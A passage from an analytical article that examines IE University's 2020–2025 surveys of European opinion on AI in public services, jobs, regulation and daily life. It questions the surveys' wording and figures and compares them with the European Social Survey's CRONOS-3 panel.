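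The British 54% comes from the question about bad uses of AI. On the question about hackers, the British figure was 63.5%, slightly below the European figure, and Poland's was the highest at 74.6%. Biometric Update (2024) correctly reported the 40%. IE University still describes the result on its survey page as concern about the hacking of elections "through AI".

### Public services

The 2024 questions about public services are the most useful of the set, because they name actual decisions and let people choose how much control to give up. For each of six uses, people could support full automation, support AI with some human supervision, or oppose it. IE University reports these results:

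| Decision | Fully automatic | With supervision | Total in favor | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching job seekers to openings | 24.5% | 54.4% | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| Optimizing city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 64.9% | 35.1% |
| Welfare eligibility and amounts | 12.4% | 46.2% | 58.6% | 41.4% |
| Eligibility for immigration visas | 9.8% | 39.6% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
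| Eligibility for parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 36.0% | 64.0% |

Support falls as the possible harm to an individual rises. A bad parole decision can keep someone in prison, whereas a bad job suggestion wastes only a few minutes. Fewer than a quarter of respondents wanted full automation for any of the six uses, and at least twice as many preferred some human supervision for each. But "some human supervision" could mean an official who studies each case or one who approves hundreds a day without reading them. The second is the automation bias that Medaglia warns about.

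The supervised option also explains why support for AI on the welfare question looks so much higher than in 2021. That year, 30% preferred AI to a human. In 2024, 58.6% accepted AI, but most of them wanted a human involved. The 2021 question didn't offer that answer, so the two figures are not evidence that trust in AI doubled.

The British were the most skeptical of nearly every use of AI. Britain was the only country where a majority (61.0%) opposed AI in welfare decisions, and 79.5% opposed it in parole decisions, which a majority accepted only in Romania (55.8%).

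In response to a separate question, 74.9% were in favor of the police and the military using AI to support their operations, with facial recognition and biometric surveillance as the examples. The oldest group was more in favor (79.7%) than the youngest (70.1%), the reverse of the usual age pattern. People seem more willing to let AI help catch a suspect than help decide when to release a prisoner, though the word "support" implies that officers stay in charge.

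Comparisons with public servants need care because only 47 of them answered. IE University reports that 96.0% would let AI match job seekers to openings without supervision, but the percentages in that chart are impossible for a group of that size. The figure is also far higher than for the other five uses, where between 2.2% and 42.2% of public servants wanted full automation. Perhaps it is the total share in favor, mislabeled; for traffic, that total was 97.8%. The results for the other five uses still partly support the report's claim that public servants favor wider use of AI, sometimes without supervision. Public servants were much more likely than citizens to accept AI for traffic, tax returns (86.4% in favor) and welfare (73.9%). A larger share also wanted full automation of all three, though only the gap for traffic is large. For visas and parole, total support was just 2 to 4 percentage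 points higher than among citizens, which means little in so small a group, and a smaller share wanted full automation.

The difference between citizens and public servants over consent is more believable. Among citizens, 86.5% thought governments should get their approval before using AI for these services, compared with 54.5% of public servants. The citizens' figure was above 80% in every country, so most of the people who were happy for AI to match job seekers still wanted a say first. The center did not ask what form approval should take, and a referendum, a vote in parliament and an online consultation would place very different demands on a government. Many governments already use AI in public services, and in seven of the ten countries at least half of respondents did not know that theirs did.

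## What Europeans say about AI, jobs, regulation and daily life

In every edition of its survey from 2020 to 2024, the center asked whether governments should "limit automation by law in order to save jobs and prevent technological unemployment". Most of the real increase in support seems to have come in 2023, although the published shares in favor rose with every edition, from 44% to 47%, 58%, 68% and 69.4%.

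### Limits on automation

In 2020 and 2021, people could answer "I don't know". For 2021, IE University reported 47% in favor, 34% against and 19% undecided. The center left undecided people out of its 2023 and 2024 results. Without them, support in 2021 was already 58%. The table leaves them out in every year, on the assumption that the 2022 figures already exclude them.

| Country | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
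|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 43% | 33% | 46% | 35% | 62% |
| France | 71% | 72% | 81% | 83% | 71% |
| Germany | 54% | 45% | 45% | 58% | 56% |
| Italy | 54% | 63% | 56% | 75% | 71% |
| Netherlands | 59% | 59% | 53% | 63% | 68% |
| Poland | 48% | 64% | 59% | 71% | 72% |
| Romania | – | – | 68% | 71% | 72% |
| Spain | 53% | 70% | 72% | 82% | 77% |
| Sweden | – | 57% | 50% | 75% | 71% |
| United Kingdom | 59% | 61% | 51% | 72% | 73% |
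| Europe | 55% | 58% | 58% | 68% | 69% |

The rise in 2023 was 10 percentage points. IE University called it a spike of 18%, which is correct only as a relative increase and is easy to misread because the same sentence gives the two percentages. The chart also shows relative increases for countries, so Sweden's "+50.2%" means a rise of 25 points.

IE University suggests that ChatGPT and similar tools may have caused the rise. The timing fits, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a month after the center published that year's edition. Support rose in nine of the ten countries, and by at least 9 points in seven of them.

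But the samples may have changed too, since the center started balancing them by education at some point after 2021. This matters because graduates are less likely to support limits. In the 2020 edition, IE University reported that 37% of people with a university education supported them, compared with 53% of those with the least schooling. If the center began this balancing in 2023, and it cut the share of graduates from, say, 60% to 35%, that alone would have raised support by about 4 points.

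Estonia is the oddest case. Support there fell from 45.6% in 2022 to 35.2% in 2023, then jumped to 61.8% in 2024. The jump is more than three times the roughly 8 points that chance might produce. It is also hard to believe that opinion really changed that much, since Estonians were the most optimistic about AI at work a year later.

Someone may have swapped the yes and no figures for Estonia in 2024 by mistake. The true figure would then be 38.2%, close to those of the four earlier years. This is only a guess, but it would change the trend, because the European average would be about 67%, slightly lower than in 2023. Either way, average support in the other nine countries fell from 72% to 70%.

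Results for other countries also vary a lot between editions. France's figure fell by 11 points in 2024, and the United Kingdom's went from 61% to 51% to 72% in successive editions. The European average is probably more reliable than any one country's results.

The question also makes it easy to say yes, because it mentions the jobs a law would save but no drawbacks, such as higher prices, and does not specify what the law would forbid. In 2020 the center told people that some experts expected self-driving vehicles to destroy millions of jobs, then asked a more balanced question about the vehicles. Half of Europeans chose to support the vehicles and find alternatives for the displaced workers, while 32% wanted to ban or restrict the vehicles. Some people who want to limit automation may therefore care more about what happens to the workers than about stopping the machines.

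Support for limits was also high before ChatGPT. In 2019 the Center for the Governance of Change found that 72% of respondents favored capping the number of jobs that businesses can replace with machines, and 74% would allow machines to take over only dangerous or unhealthy jobs. Respondents presumably did not mean the second rule literally, since it would outlaw cash machines, and were expressing a general worry about jobs.

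Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist who commented on the 2020 results, thought Europeans' attitudes were strikingly negative by historical standards. He noted that only 5% of the people who sent proposals to the Roosevelt government during the Great Depression suggested restricting automation. But those people volunteered their own ideas, which is very different from agreeing with one that a pollster suggests.

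Younger people favored legal limits more than older people did in both 2020 and 2021. In 2021, 53% of 18- to 24-year-olds were in favor and 27% against, while people over 64 were slightly more likely to be against than in favor. People may have been thinking about their own careers, since most of the oldest group have retired. Of the 47 public servants in the 2024 edition, 74.4% opposed such laws, the opposite of the public's view.

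IE University announced the 2023 result with a headline that 68% of Europeans wanted "government restrictions on AI to protect jobs", but the question asked about automation, which also includes factory robots and self-service checkouts. The 68% therefore does not measure support for restricting AI. Many respondents probably had AI in mind that summer, but others could have wanted to restrict warehouse robots without objecting to chatbots.

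### Who should regulate AI, and what for

When people in the 2023 survey had to choose whom they trusted most to regulate AI, 44% chose the EU. National governments and corporations such as Microsoft and Google were nearly tied, at 28% or 29% each.

IE University says that 44% of respondents trust the EU more than their own countries. This is slightly wrong, because respondents who chose corporations did not say whether they preferred the EU or their own government. Among those who chose one of those two, about 60% chose the EU, so the center could have made a stronger claim.

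Spain was the most favorable to the EU, at 64%. In the United Kingdom, which is outside the EU, 51% preferred their own government and 25% chose the EU. The French also put their own government first, by 39% to 33%. In Romania, 41% trusted corporations most and 15% the government. Respondents could not choose an independent regulator, an international body or "none of these".

One of the center's main findings that year was that 88% wanted the EU to take an active role in technological development. This total combines people who want quite different things:

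- 34% wanted the EU to lead in creating new technologies.
- 30% wanted it to set global rules.
- 24% wanted it to encourage competition and regulate less.

It would be a mistake to treat the whole 88% as a mandate for regulation.

Asked about the main goal of AI regulation, 34% of respondents chose transparency and accountability, 33% privacy, 27% human rights and 6% eliminating bias. IE University emphasized transparency, but its lead over privacy is well within the margin of error and depends on Estonia, where 60% chose it. Across the other nine countries, privacy led by about 35% to 32% on average, and in France 49% chose it.

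The low figure for bias may understate concern about discrimination, since some respondents may have counted it under human rights. When asked separately which group AI could discriminate against most, 35% chose the elderly, 22% people on low incomes and 20% ethnic minorities. Only 8% of all respondents, and 11% of women, chose women.

If an AI algorithm or robot causes harm, 44% of respondents would hold its creators responsible, 31% the person or organization using it, and 19% governments, for failing to regulate it effectively. Another 6% would hold no one responsible. Italians were the most likely to blame governments (33%). People could pick only one answer, although several parties often share responsibility for an accident. It's also unclear whether "the people who created the algorithm" meant the company or its programmers, which would matter a lot in a law.

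### AI in daily life

In the 2025 edition, IE University asked more about personal choices. The main results were:

| Question | Europe | Country contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI more likely to make your life easier at work or threaten your job and income? | 54.6% easier, 45.4% threat | Easier: Estonia 67.3%, France 33.0% |
| Would you prefer a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes or a flawless AI boss? | 90.3% human | Human: at least 84% in every country |
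| Should your child learn with the help of AI or only from human teachers? | 77.2% only human teachers | Only human: France 85.3%, Netherlands 81.1% |
| Would you let an AI manage your personal finances? | 81.2% no | Yes: Estonia 29.3%, Netherlands 7.6% |
| Should apps, videos or ads clearly say when a voice or image comes from AI? | 85.5% yes | Yes: about 79% in Italy, the lowest |
| Should Europe invest more in AI, or keep public spending on other priorities? | 71.0% other priorities | More for AI: Germany 40.3%, France 21.0% |

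The center summed up several of these results as a "wall of skepticism", a description that fits some of them better than others. On work, the highlights include the near-half who see a threat but omit the majority who expect an easier life. The two answers are compatible, since AI could make a translator's job easier before eliminating it.

Respondents were almost evenly split on whether AI would mostly replace low-skilled jobs (50.7%) or high-skilled ones (49.3%). In Poland 62.6% chose high-skilled jobs, while in Germany 62.3% chose low-skilled ones.

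The question about bosses produced the most lopsided result, but it reveals little about whether people trust AI, because respondents had to assume that the AI was flawless. Someone could accept that and still want a human boss who understands a family emergency or whom they can argue with. The result is good evidence that people value a human in that role.

The question about children has a similar problem. IE University reports that 77% oppose AI in their children's education, but the question was about preference, and a parent who prefers human teachers might still tolerate a program that helps with spelling. The question did not specify the child's age or the kind of help. The question about managing money did not distinguish between an AI that recommends a savings account and one that can move a pension into shares. It also did not compare AI with human advisers, whom many people would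 not let manage their savings either.

The spending result depends heavily on the alternative offered. Respondents chose between spending more on AI and keeping what was described as the present focus on education and healthcare, which are popular with almost everyone. They could therefore reject extra money for AI without proposing any change. More men than women were willing to spend more on AI (37.6% compared with 20.9%).

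A question about informational videos gives better evidence of distrust, because it is directly about trust and includes a neutral answer. If they knew a video had been made with AI, 59.9% of respondents would trust its information less than if only humans had made it, 34.8% would trust it the same, and 5.3% would trust it more. France was again the most skeptical, with 75.3% saying they would trust such videos less.

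Doubts about AI videos may help to explain why labels are so popular. In 2023 only 27% of respondents were confident that they could tell AI-generated fakes from real content, while 46% were not confident and 27% were neutral. IE University wrote that most people were not confident, but 46% is short of a majority. Viewers also give up nothing when content is labelled. Support for labels in 2025 rose with age, from 79.3% among the youngest to 90.2% among people aged 65 and over.

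In 2024, 20.8% of respondents said they would consider an AI companion that could converse, keep them company and potentially form a "romantic" relationship. The share was higher among men (26.2%) than women (15.6%), and Poland had the highest of any country (37.1%). The center labeled its country chart as showing who would have a romantic relationship with AI, but some of these people may have wanted only the conversation.

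### Is distrust growing?

In 2025 the center described a "growing distrust of automation", but it had no earlier figures to support the claim of growth. Answers to the most similar older questions, the best available comparison, do not show a clear increase in distrust.

Worry about work was already common in 2019, when 56% were worried about robots doing most human work and 30% were enthusiastic. In 2020, 65% thought that no robot or computer would do their job better than them within ten years. In 2025, 45.4% saw a threat to their job and income, but this does not necessarily mean that confidence has faded, because a machine that is no better than a worker can still threaten the worker's income if it is cheaper.

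People were also reluctant to hand over personal decisions well before 2025. In the second 2021 report, IE University found that 25% would rather have AI than a human decide on their mortgage loan. In 2025, 18.8% would let AI manage their finances. These are different tasks, and the claim about AI's accuracy in the 2021 question probably raised the first figure. No more than 20% preferred AI to a human for their diagnosis in 2021, and in 2023, 18% would trust an AI's diagnosis over a doctor's if the two disagreed.

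The best evidence for growing resistance is the rise in support for limiting automation between 2022 and 2023. The center dropped that question in 2025, when another result would have been most useful.

### Comparison with the European Social Survey

The most useful comparison is with CRONOS-3, a randomly selected panel run by the European Social Survey. Members can answer on paper, so the panel can include people who are never online. CESSDA (2026), a consortium of European social-science data archives, summarized an analysis of the panel's AI questions by Lasse Marz and Anja-Kristin Abendroth of Bielefeld University. The data come from 11 countries in 2024 and 2025, but only France, Poland and the United Kingdom are also among the ten countries the center surveyed.

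The two surveys are fairly close on jobs. In CRONOS-3, about 40% thought AI put their jobs at risk, compared with 45.4% in the center's survey. The gap could be due to the different countries surveyed or to the center's forced choice, which may have pulled its figure toward 50%.

Both surveys also suggest that people no longer see automation as a threat mainly to low-skilled workers. In CRONOS-3, 47% of people with higher education felt at risk, one of the highest shares of any group. The center found in 2020 that graduates were less keen on legal limits, which is consistent with this result because people can expect automation to affect them and still oppose such limits. The 2020 survey also took place before ChatGPT, when many graduates had less reason to worry about their own work.

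Survey results on comfort with AI at work seem to conflict. A clear majority in CRONOS-3 felt uncomfortable with AI in their workplace, while 54.6% in the center's survey expected it to make their work easier. The wording probably explains much of the difference. In the center's survey, the optimistic answer was the only suitable one for people who dislike the idea of AI at work but do not expect to lose any income, so the 54.6% is not a measure of how many Europeans welcome AI at work.

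Acceptance of AI in the CRONOS-3 results also varied by task. Only about a quarter of respondents were comfortable with AI handling the administrative parts of their own job, but around 40% to 55% accepted uses that assist employees, such as administrative support or training. Support was much lower for hiring decisions and monitoring staff. This resembles the center's 2024 results on public services, where people accepted AI more readily for job matching than for parole. It also fits the rejection of an AI boss, since hiring and monitoring are a large part of a boss's job.

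The share of people who accept AI in staff training is roughly twice the 22.8% who wanted AI to help teach their child. Parents may be more cautious about children than about adults, but the questions also differed. For children, the center made people choose between AI's help and human teachers alone, while an employee can accept AI in training without giving anything up.

Many respondents may have had little experience with the AI they were judging. In CRONOS-3, the share who used AI for tasks such as writing text at least several times a month ranged from about 17% in Hungary to 31% in Austria. A substantial share in every country never used it. Regular use was higher in countries where more people considered themselves digitally skilled. These figures are one to two years old, and some people who rejected an AI teacher or financial manager may have tried one since.
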